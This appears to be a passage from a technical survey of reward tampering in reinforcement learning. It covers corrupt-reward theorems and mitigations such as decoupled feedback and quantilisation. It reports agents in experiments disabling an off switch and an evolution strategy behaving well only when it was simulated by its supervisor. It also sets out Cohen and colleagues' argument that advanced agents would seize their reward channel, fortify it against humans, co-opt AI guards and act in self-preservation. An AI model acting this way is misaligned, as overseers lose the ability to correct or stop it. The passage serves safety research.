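- **Virtual Sarsa** uses the value of an action drawn from the agent's policy, before any change.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the value of the action that actually took effect.

With enough exploration, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the optimal policy for an environment without interruptions. Empirical Sarsa, when it converges, accounts for interruptions at later steps but not at the current one. Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by total reward, account for interruptions at every step.

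Virtual Sarsa behaves like Q-learning, even though Q-learning is off-policy and Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that it evaluates the policy the agent is following. This counts against earlier researchers' suspicion that the algorithms behave differently because some are on-policy and others are off-policy.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on two small grids. In one, the agent could disable an off switch before a supervisor used it. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy disabled it. In the other, drinking whisky gave a small reward but made most later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, and the other two avoided it. An agent that ignores changes to its actions is easier to interrupt, but it also fails to avoid damage to itself.

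In a third test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it do a real task, and aborted the task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor aborted the real task every time. They earned less reward, but their behaviour made the flaw obvious.

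Everitt and colleagues infer that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and that some versions of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering. The comparison works because a new reward function, like a supervisor, can make the agent's later actions differ from those it would choose now. But this does not make ordinary Q-learning safe from reward tampering, because an agent that learns from whatever reward it receives can still learn that changing the reward function increases that reward.

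The result also depends on how the designers record an interruption. If they log the action the agent selected and treat the interruption as part of the environment's response, Q-learning will account for the interruption.

### Learning what the user intended

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but does not plan for them. A direct-learning agent does both, by maximising the intended reward and treating the user's corrections as evidence about it. If $d$ stands for the user's data, $s$ for the states and $a$ for the actions, its beliefs follow Bayes' rule:

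$$P(\theta_* \mid s,d,a) \;\propto\; P(\theta_*)\,P(s,d \mid \theta_*,a)$$

Suppose the agent on the grid assigns equal probability to the user wanting only diamonds and the user wanting only rocks. If it delivers the rocks without visiting the user first, its expected reward is ½ × 2 − ½ × 2 = 0 per step. Delivering the diamond, or all three objects, also has an expected reward of 0. If it visits the user first, it learns which to deliver, and its expected reward is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 per step.

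The agent would do better if the answer turned out to be rocks, since there are two of them. But it gains nothing by pressuring the user to say "rocks". It knows that it would then hear "rocks" whatever the user wanted, so the answer would not change its beliefs, and its expected reward would stay at 0.

This learning process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the agent learns about facts it cannot change. Under assumptions like the three above, the agent's only incentive regarding the user's data is to make it more informative. Even that incentive can be harmful, because the agent might interrogate the user by force.

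A programmer can easily lose this property accidentally by estimating the intended reward function from past data and using that estimate to score future plans. The resulting agent is TI-ignoring and assigns no value to visiting the user. To value the visit, the agent has to score each possible future using what it would learn along the way.

The main difficulty is specifying the likelihood $P(s,d \mid \theta_*,a)$, which describes how the user's behaviour depends on what the user wants. The designer has to specify it because the agent never observes the true reward and so cannot learn this relationship from data. A common choice assumes the user acts roughly rationally to get the task done, but this does not describe a user the agent has manipulated. If the likelihood is wrong, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

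The agent must also be unable to change the intended function. If the function is defined as whatever people want at the time, the agent has a reason to change what they want. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a drug that makes people easy to satisfy because they care only about taking it.

Another design avoids specifying the likelihood. The agent uses the reward function that *would have resulted* if it had followed a fixed safe policy. On the grid, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can infer that this policy would have led to a function that rewards diamonds, and it maximises that function whatever values the parameter squares now hold. Its only incentive involving the implemented function is to learn more about what the function would have been under the safe policy.

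Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the method with a robot that is supposed to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Because it is rewarded for each sale, the robot gives everyone a wristband. If the reward instead depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID, the robot gives wristbands and sells drinks only to people it believes are adults. Checking every ID would be a nuisance, but the safe policy does not have to be a good way to run the venue because the robot never has to follow it.

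The drawback is that the agent responds to corrections in an imagined history, so it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made if the agent had followed the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest making such an agent TI-ignoring about changes to its learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can then replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no incentive to prevent this.

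### When the whole agent is in the environment

All these designs put the reward function inside the environment but leave the decision-maker outside it. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, call such agents partially embedded. The paper starts with AIXI and moves its parts into the environment one at a time: the reward signal, the reward function, the observations and finally the beliefs. The agent's incentives depend on how these parts are connected. An agent whose reward comes directly from the state gains nothing by falsifying its observations, but one whose reward depends on beliefs stored in memory may have a reason to overwrite them.

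Majha and colleagues added some of these options to the *AIXIjs* grids, including a tile that makes the reward function return the maximum in every state. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently used such tiles. The model still assumes that the agent has clearly defined channels for its actions and observations.

Orseau and Ring remove that assumption in their 2012 model, in which the environment computes the agent. If $\pi_t$ is the agent's code and memory at step $t$, and $\rho$ gives the probability of what the environment turns them into, the value of a history is

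$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

where $u$ is the utility and $\gamma_t$ the weight on step $t$. AIXI's formula has a maximum at every step, because the agent chooses each action. This one has none. The only maximum is over the initial program $\pi_1$, up to some length limit. Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever writes that program makes a genuine choice, and that even the programmers are part of the environment. Once the program starts running, the boundary between agent and environment may blur or disappear.

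Optimality is also harder to define. An environment that contains the agent's code can treat agents differently based on that code. For any reinforcement-learning agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. A related problem, raised in MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, is that AIXI defines rationality only by means of an agent much bigger than the environment it has to learn about.

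Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent inside its environment can fail at even a trivial choice. Suppose an agent can take either \$5 or \$10 and knows its own source code. It searches for a proof of what it would get in each case, takes the \$5 if it proves that this pays more, and otherwise takes the \$10. Consider the statement "if I take the \$5 I get \$5, and if I take the \$10 I get \$0":

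1. If the agent proved this statement, it would take the \$5.
2. The statement would then be true. The agent would get \$5, and the part about the \$10 would hold because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of the statement would make it true. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable.

Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the \$5. Probabilities do not help an agent that already knows what it will do, because the expected result of an action with probability zero is 0/0.

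Whether tampering is an instrumental goal depends on whether it would raise the agent's reward, so we have to compare the reward with and without tampering. A causal influence diagram allows this comparison by treating each decision as something the agent can set freely. Demski and Garrabrant list as an open problem how an agent that is part of its own environment should reason about actions it will not take.

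## Learning the task from rewards that may be corrupt

A direct-learning agent has to know how the user's feedback depends on what the user wants. An agent without that knowledge can learn only from its observed rewards, some of which may be false. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked how well such an agent can still do the intended task.

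Their model is the corrupt reward Markov decision process. Every state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ and a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads 1. The shower's corruption function turns every true reward into 1, while the kitchen's leaves the reward unchanged. The robot doesn't know these functions, only a class $\mathcal M$ of possible worlds that includes the real one.

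The model doesn't distinguish between tampering, a broken sensor and a badly chosen reward, so the *CoastRunners* boat counts as a case of corruption too. The agent's score is its regret, measured in true reward:

$$\text{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t) = \max_{\pi'} \dot G_t(\mu,\pi') - \dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$$

Here $\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$ is the total true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect over $t$ steps in world $\mu$. A policy's worst-case regret is its highest regret in any world of the class. A regret of 1 per step means that the agent gets no true reward when a policy that knew the world would get the maximum.

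### When any corruption is possible

If the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation.

The proof pairs each world $\mu$ with a mirror world $\mu^-$. The true reward of every state in the mirror world is $1 - \dot R(s)$, and the corruption functions compensate, so the observed rewards are the same as in $\mu$. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart and behaves identically in both. Whatever true reward it collects in one, it misses in the other, so its two returns add up to $t$. Let $G$ be its true return in $\mu$, and let $G_{\max}$ and $G_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest that any policy could get there. The best possible return in the mirror world is $t - G_{\min}$, so the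 two regrets add up to

$$(G_{\max} - G) + \bigl[(t - G_{\min}) - (t - G)\bigr] = G_{\max} - G_{\min}$$

At least one of them is half of this total or more, which is the largest regret any policy can have in $\mu$. Choosing $\mu$ to be the world where this total is largest gives the theorem.

The house robot makes a mistake by standing in the shower if the shower's reading is false, or by baking cakes if the reading for cakes is false. If one of the two is worth 1 and the other 0, a robot that tosses a coin loses half the available reward on average in either case, which matches the bound. With more options, the worst-case regret can exceed the bound. If only one room in ten is worth anything, and the readings are the same whichever room it is, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 0.9 per step.

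### Limits on corruption

The agent can learn the task only if something limits the corruption, and much of the literature assumes limits that would not hold for a faulty shower. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses rewards that flip at random with probability $p$. When automatic tests score every answer, the expected learning signal keeps its direction but is multiplied by $1-2p$, so if 30% of rewards flip, 40% of the signal remains. The paper notes that this holds for random flips but not for faulty verifiers in general.

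*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) lets an adversary replace each reward with probability $\varepsilon$. Some error is still unavoidable, and the proof again uses two worlds that look the same to the learner. Another common approach sets a budget for the total corruption. In *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026), the budget adds up the largest error at each step of every episode. A single state whose reward is always off by 1 uses at least one unit per episode, so the budget would have to keep growing throughout training.

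Everitt and colleagues instead limit the number of corrupt states. The designers guarantee that some states are safe, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory. At most $q$ of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt, and the reward observed in them can be wrong by any amount on every visit.

They also assume an easy environment, which makes their negative result stronger. The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay wherever it likes. High true rewards are common among the risky states. For every $\delta$, at most a fraction $\delta$ of these states have a true reward below $\delta$, so at least half have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

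### Why wanting the true reward is not enough

The high-regret theorem concerns two Bayesian agents. Both start with a probability for each world in the class and update these probabilities as they observe rewards. One maximises expected observed reward. The other maximises expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence. For any number $n \ge 2$ of risky states, there is a class of easy worlds, each with at most two corrupt states, in which the worst-case regret of both agents approaches $1 - 1/n$ per step.

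Four rooms are enough to show why. Nothing is corrupt in world A, while rooms 1 and 4 are corrupt in world B:

| Room | Observed reward | True reward in A | True reward in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

After visiting every room, an agent that maximises observed reward settles in room 4. In world B it then gets 1/4 per step when it could get 1. An agent that tries to maximise true reward also settles there if it considers A much more likely than B. If it considers them equally likely, it chooses room 3, which is worth 3/4 in both. But the class also contains a world with the same readings where room 3 is worth 1/4 and room 1 is worth 1. Whichever room the agent chooses, it has a regret of 3/4 in some world with the same readings. With 100 rooms the regret would be 0.99.

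The proof requires the agent seeking true reward to strictly prefer one state once it has seen them all, which holds for almost every choice of starting probabilities. The theorem is also about the worst world in the class. If world B is a one-in-a-thousand case, an agent that knows this loses little on average by staying in room 4, but it can't check that estimate from the rewards it observes. Corruption may also be much more common in the states an agent chooses than in states generally, because a falsely high reading gives the agent a reason to choose a state.

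### Judging a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no reports from other states that could reveal an inflated reward. Decoupled feedback can provide such reports, because an agent in state $s$ receives a report $\hat R_s(s')$ about the reward of a randomly chosen state $s'$, which may differ from $s$. For example, the house robot could stand in the kitchen and ask a person what the reward for showering is.

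Whether a report is corrupt now depends on the state in which the agent receives it, as it would with a faulty sensor. Reports are always correct in safe states and are corrupt in at most $q$ of the other states.

The paper's example has two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. With decoupled feedback, the agent receives the same two reports in both states:

| Feedback | Reports received in $s_1$ | Reports received in $s_2$ | Possible true rewards of $(s_1, s_2)$ |
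|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | $s_1$ is 0, $s_2$ is 1 | $s_1$ is 0, $s_2$ is 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | $s_1$ is 0 | $s_2$ is 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. If the true rewards were anything but (0, 1), the reports in both states would contain an error, so the true rewards must be (0, 1). With ordinary feedback, the agent can exclude only (1, 0), because one corrupt state could explain any of the other possibilities.

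In general, the agent can learn every true reward if, for each state, it can receive reports about that state either in a safe state or in more than $2q$ different states. The agent can trust a report received in a safe state. Otherwise, it uses the reward given by the majority of the reports. With $q = 2$ and reports from five states, at most two reports are wrong, so at least three give the true reward.

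In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has collected every report. This takes at most $4D|\mathcal A|^{2D}|\mathcal S|^3$ steps in expectation, where $|\mathcal A|$ and $|\mathcal S|$ are the numbers of actions and states, and $D$ is the largest expected number of steps between any two states by the quickest route. For 25 states, 4 actions and $D = 5$, the bound is about 330 billion steps, so the theorem shows that learning is possible but not that it is practical.

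Once the agent knows the true rewards, a standard algorithm brings its average regret to zero. The average regret of the Bayesian agent seeking true reward therefore also goes to zero. By definition, this agent has the lowest expected regret, but if it kept losing a fixed amount per step in some world, its expected regret would exceed that of the explore-then-learn method.

Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the theorem's condition only when nothing is corrupt, because the agent gets information about a state's reward only from that state. Everitt and colleagues think two alternatives could realistically meet it. A supervisor could evaluate situations carefully while the agent is in the laboratory, or the agent could learn what people value from stories, which it can hear in many places and which can describe almost any state.

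"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" expresses less confidence in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward from the actions of a person it works with. The agent can usually learn from those actions only about states within easy reach. In the paper's example, the agent always sees the person trying to stay in state $s_2$, but half the time the person ends up in $s_1$. The person may want to stay and often fail, or may be trying to leave while a sensor fault in $s_2$ makes the agent misread the attempt. An agent that considers faults unlikely concludes that the person prefers $s_2$, so it stays there, which is the worst choice if the person wanted to leave. Nothing it can observe in $s_1$ would correct the mistake.

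A majority vote corrects faulty sensors but not a mistaken supervisor. If the supervisor wrongly thinks showering is valuable, the robot receives the same wrong report in every room. Everitt and colleagues suggest analysing such errors under other assumptions. They also leave open what happens if the agent can't tell which state it is in or can change the corruption itself, for example by building a delusion box. The later decoupled approval algorithm applies a similar idea to feedback about actions.

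### Using the shape of the reward

An agent without decoupled feedback may still be able to detect corruption if it knows something about the true reward. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true reward changes gradually between states. The designer supplies a distance $d(x,y)$ between states, and the true rewards of $x$ and $y$ never differ by more than that distance. Corrupt states break this rule more severely than any uncorrupted state does.

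The algorithm ranks states by how badly they break the rule, then marks them as corrupt one at a time, starting with the worst, until the remaining states are consistent. It then gives each corrupt state the lowest reward that the rule allows. On one test grid, the rewards of tiles one step apart should differ by at most 1, but a corner tile showed a reward of 11 beside a neighbour worth 7.

A standard learning algorithm went straight to a corrupt corner and collected a true return of 48. When the corrupt tiles were detected, the same algorithm collected 64, the same as when it had access to the true rewards, but it needed about twice as many episodes. It also succeeded on a second grid where the best route crossed corrupt tiles, a case the optimality proof doesn't cover.

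This method would probably catch a register that jumped to 10<sup>16</sup>. It would miss a false reward that rose gradually from tile to tile, and it would wrongly discount a real prize in an otherwise worthless area. To avoid both errors, the designer has to choose the distance well, which requires knowing a lot about the task beforehand.

### Choosing at random among good states

Quantilisation needs neither extra feedback nor a measure of distance. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a framework for error-tolerant agents. In the version Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there.

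The proof of its regret bound is a short count. In an easy environment without designated safe states, at least $(1-\delta)|\mathcal S|$ states reach the threshold. At most $q$ of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth nothing. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)|\mathcal S|}\right)$$

A higher threshold raises the first factor but leaves fewer good states to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}$, which gives an average regret of at most

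$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}\right)^2$$

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the bound on regret is about 0.06. In a world of 2,000 states with two corrupt ones, the agent would choose among at least 63 states. The agents in the high-regret theorem could have a regret of 0.9995 in the same world. The bound weakens to 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupt and to 0.53 when 10% are.

Randomness helps because an agent that always picks the state with the highest observed reward will pick a corrupt one whenever corruption produces that reward. If corrupt states were scattered at random, randomness would not help. Many learning algorithms occasionally take random actions, but if most actions lead to a corrupt state, random ones usually will too. Quantilisation avoids this by choosing randomly among states, regardless of how many actions lead to each.

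Most tasks don't let an agent collect reward by standing still. For these tasks, Everitt and colleagues define a version that chooses among policies that get their reward from different states. This version's bound may be much weaker, and they consider the version too demanding to run.

They tested the simple idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the empty tiles 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps:

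| Agent | Observed reward, 4 goals | True reward, 4 goals | True reward, 2 goals | True reward, 1 goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.657 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.035 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.918 | 0.738 ± 0.35 | 0.594 | 0.378 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.926 | 0.666 ± 0.39 | 0.621 | 0.133 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.915 | 0.765 ± 0.32 | 0.504 | 0.049 |

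With four goals, Q-learning and the quantilising agents had almost the same observed reward, so monitoring it alone would not have shown which agents were doing the task. The quantilising agents' true reward varied widely because it depended mostly on a single choice of tile in each run. If they were equally likely to choose any of the four goals or the one corrupt tile, their true reward would average 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.36, which is close to what the researchers measured.

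An agent that chose evenly among the goals and the corrupt tile would average 0.6 with two goals and 0.45 with one. The agents came near 0.6 with two goals, but with one goal, two of the three fell far below 0.45, so they must have settled on the corrupt tile much more than half the time. The grid is also not an easy environment in the theorem's sense, because most of its tiles are worth only 0.1. The experiment therefore supports quantilisation where good options outnumber corrupt ones, and gives little reason to trust it elsewhere.

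Taylor's original version ranks human demonstrations by the reward function and imitates a random one from the top fraction $f$, so it takes no action more than $1/f$ times as often as the demonstrators did. A robot that imitates the top-ranked tenth of human demonstrations of can collecting will tamper at most ten times as often as the demonstrators did, and won't tamper at all if they never did.

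Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that this guarantee is the best available when the reward function can overrate behaviour by any amount but underrate it only by a limited amount. If it can underrate behaviour by any amount, plain imitation has the better guarantee. In three simulated tasks, all the quantilising agents did better than agents that maximised a flawed reward. One quantilising agent did substantially better than plain imitation in a hopping task, but quantilising agents did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

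Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted set of actions would come from and how a designer would choose the fraction. Making the fraction smaller seems to improve performance until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. They add that a quantilising agent has no particular reason to keep quantilising when it modifies itself or builds another agent.

A recent method for language models similarly randomises the choice between answers. A common technique generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that a learned reward function scores highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that, if the function's errors are normally distributed, the expected error in the chosen answer's score grows without limit as $n$ increases. With a randomised choice, the expected error levels off at $\sigma_r^2/\sigma$, where $\sigma_r$ is the spread of the errors and $\sigma$ is the amount of randomness.

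### Reward as evidence

Some authors argue that an agent should treat reward as evidence about what is valuable and not as the thing to maximise. In 2016, Everitt and Hutter worked this out as value reinforcement learning. The agent starts with a probability $C(u)$ for each possible utility function $u$ and learns from reward which is the true one. If $B(s \mid a)$ and $B(r \mid s)$ are its predictions of the next state and the observed reward, an action is worth

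$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} C(u \mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

This agent tampers exactly as much as one that maximises reward. When it observes reward $r$ in state $s$, it keeps only the utility functions that give $s$ the value $r$. It then values the state at $r$ regardless of how the reward was produced, so $V(a)$ is the expected observed reward.

Suppose a chess agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores losing at −1 and 1/3 to one that scores losing at +1. Both score a neutral position at 0. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to 1. If it does, it will become certain that losing was the goal, so it values this plan at 1.

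Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting which actions the agent may take. In every state an action might lead to, the rewards the agent predicts must have the same probabilities as its beliefs about the utility function imply. A sensor fixed at 1 will certainly read 1, but the agent gives only a 1/3 chance that losing is worth 1, so it may not fix the sensor. Under this constraint the value of an action becomes

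$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{u} C(u)\,u(s)$$

Losing is now worth −1/3, and the neutral position is worth 0. In a toy model with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose a state whose sensor was fixed at the maximum. Under most settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states with undistorted rewards.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also assumes the reward is accurate unless the agent deliberately distorts it. That assumption is false if the shower was faulty before the robot arrived. Designers could set the starting probabilities using a few states where they know the reward is accurate, so this method may need safe states too.

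*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) applies the idea to natural minds. It treats a reward signal as evidence of "basic value", much as the image on the retina is evidence of how far away something is. The online post *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* makes a similar proposal about people. In its example, someone who tastes escamoles (edible ant larvae) and enjoys them might conclude that they are good. In an online comment, paul dfr suggests that an agent unsure whether its reward is accurate would have reason to avoid irreversible actions.

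De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, because wireheading would mean deliberately giving itself misleading evidence. The agent could discount a manufactured reward, as people discount an optical illusion once they know its source. This seems right for an agent that knows where the reward came from. But the agent in the high-regret theorem already treats reward as evidence, and it fails because it can't tell which reward readings are false.

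The appendix to the same talk gives the conditions for learning that the theorem's setting violates. The agent's beliefs converge on the truth if its evidence is not systematically misleading, and a simple learning rule converges if the signal is correct on average. Neither condition holds if healthy eating is what matters but the signal responds to sugar.

The talk also describes someone who wants a donut, then wants it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. The label gives information about the donut that does not come from its taste, and the evidential view depends on information of this kind. It could come from a safe state or from more than $2q$ other states, as the decoupled-feedback theorem requires. It could also come from known limits on the true reward, such as the gradual change that Mancuso and colleagues assume.

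The agent also must not be able to choose what the evidence will show. In an example from *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, and banking gives a reward of 10 while medicine gives 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose banking as the goal by asking the mother, and learns nothing from her answer.

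An agent can still manipulate the learning process even if it can't make one goal more likely than another. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides which side a chess agent plays, and the agent gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. White and Black are still equally likely to be the side that has to win, so the learning process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because it can then get the reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

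## Whether experience can show what the reward stands for

The chess agent that reverses the rule before the coin toss knows the rule, but an agent that starts without a model of its environment must learn what its rewards depend on, and more than one explanation may fit everything it has seen. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that this ambiguity would lead a sufficiently advanced agent to take control of its own reward. Designers send a large reward to tell the agent that something about the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and no observation can prove it wrong.

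### A box that displays a number

The example assumes that the problem of measuring success is already solved. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers hope the agent will learn which actions raise the number on the box, and so make the world better.

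In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two models that the agent could form of its reward. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, it equals the number that the camera sees. By Bayes' rule, the agent's relative confidence in the two models after a history $h$ is

$$\frac{P(\text{proximal} \mid h)}{P(\text{distal} \mid h)} = \frac{P(\text{proximal})}{P(\text{distal})} \times \frac{P(h \mid \text{proximal})}{P(h \mid \text{distal})}$$

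As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both models predict every past reward equally well, so the last factor is 1. An agent that started out thinking the distal model ten times as likely as the other will still think so after a million rewards.

To tell the models apart, the agent has to show the camera a number different from the one on the box. It could hold a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera while the box displays 0.4. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because the program reads whatever picture the camera sends, and this refutes the distal model. The test could only have come out this way, because everything the agent learns about its reward reaches it through the camera. Experience can therefore refute the distal model, which the designers wanted, but not the proximal model.

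Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) note in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that the computable worlds AIXI considers include one in which its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If the designers deliver the reward this way, that hypothesis is true and will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs.

### The six assumptions

The conclusion that an advanced agent would run such a test and act on the result rests on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview.

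1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. Some tasks seem to demand this. An agent that gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to use the first few to find out what scores points. The assumption can fail on a narrow task, where a policy may score well without any such reasoning.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce such agents, but has also designed a pessimistic agent that breaks the assumption.
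3. The agent does not start with a strong bias towards the distal model.
4. A test costs little. An ingenious agent with many possible actions can usually find a cheap one. A short horizon makes any test relatively expensive, and an agent that no longer receives rewards after training cannot run a test at all.
5. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, some plan probably lets it take lasting control of its reward. Physical containment could defeat this assumption if it allowed the designers to show that no such plan exists.
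6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win. People would be the opponent here, since they would try to stop the agent. The assumption fails for an agent that is not much more capable than they are.

The last assumption is close to a definition of "sufficiently advanced", so the main doubt is whether anyone will build such an agent. Cohen thinks it very unlikely that building one will prove too hard, but says it could take another 80 years.

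Using other AI systems as guards may not help. Cohen points out that a guard trained on reward would take control of its own reward if it could. A more advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and the guards would have no reason to refuse.

### How strong a bias would be enough

Whether the assumption about bias holds depends heavily on the task. For a chess program, "winning gives reward" is a far simpler hypothesis than "the program runs on a computer on Earth and gets reward when that computer registers a win." Cohen accepts that the argument fails there, since the program would never test the second hypothesis. An agent that works in the real world already has to model computers, cameras and people, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

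AIXI's weights, which halve with each extra bit of description, give a rough idea of the scale. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 a step and a test takes one step, during which the agent earns nothing. If the proximal model is true, the agent can then collect 1 on every later step. With $n$ steps left and a probability $q$ that the proximal model is true, the test is worth running when

$$(n-1)(0.6 + 0.4q) > 0.6n, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{1.5}{n-1}$$

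If the proximal model takes 5 more bits to describe than the distal one, $q$ is about 3%, and the test is worthwhile in any run longer than 50 steps. If it takes 30 more bits, $q$ is about one in a billion, and the test is worthwhile only in runs longer than about 1.6 billion steps. A bias of a few dozen bits would therefore stop most agents from testing.

It is less clear how a designer could create such a bias. One interviewer suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that this information also has to arrive by some physical route, such as a button. The proximal model then becomes "the reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which is slightly longer but still fits all the data. Cohen would like to see whether many such complications could add up to a large enough bias. A neural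 network has no explicit list of hypotheses with weights attached, so the size of the bias in a real system has to be found by experiment.

### Guarding the reward

An agent that has settled on the proximal model does best by controlling the camera's input. Cohen and colleagues add that it would guard this control indefinitely. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the 2022 paper, Cohen says the agent can always use more energy to build an "ever-more-secure fortress" for its sensors, and always will, even to guard against a comet strike. The danger is that this would leave people no energy for growing food.

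Suppose the agent has secured a register that pays 1 a step, and on each later step loses it for good with probability $p$. Its expected return is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

which is the formula that applied earlier to a robot whose owners might catch it. How much the agent gains by reducing $p$ depends on how far ahead it looks:

| Discount factor | Value at $p = 0.01$ | Value at $p = 0.001$ | Gain |
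|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 91 | 41 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 500 | 409 |

At $\gamma = 0.99$, making the register ten times safer raises its value by about 80%. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the same improvement is worth about a fiftieth of one step's reward, so the agent would make little effort to achieve it.

The gain also shrinks as the register becomes safer. When $p$ is small, the remaining risk lowers the agent's expected discounted reward by about $\gamma p/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, reducing $p$ from one in a million to one in ten million adds only about 0.009, so an agent would not give up a single step's reward for it. The claim that the agent will always put more resources into defence therefore holds only if it loses no reward by guarding. This agent loses almost none, because the register reads 1 however the agent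 uses its time and energy.

Even so, the agent would avoid a large defensive project if it added more risk to the register than it removed. Cohen makes a similar point about an agent that considers breaking open its own computer. Once the agent is almost certain of maximum reward, actions that nobody has tried before become less attractive because they might go wrong.

### Self-preservation and deception

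Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, extend the argument to what an agent does before it tampers. They compare the agent to a bear cub that people train by giving it fish. The adult bear realises it can take the fish from their hands, even if it never did so as a cub. An AI system that understood its own training could likewise work out that a memory cell had received a high value each time it was rewarded. It could infer this from its knowledge of computers, without running a test like the one with the sheet of paper.

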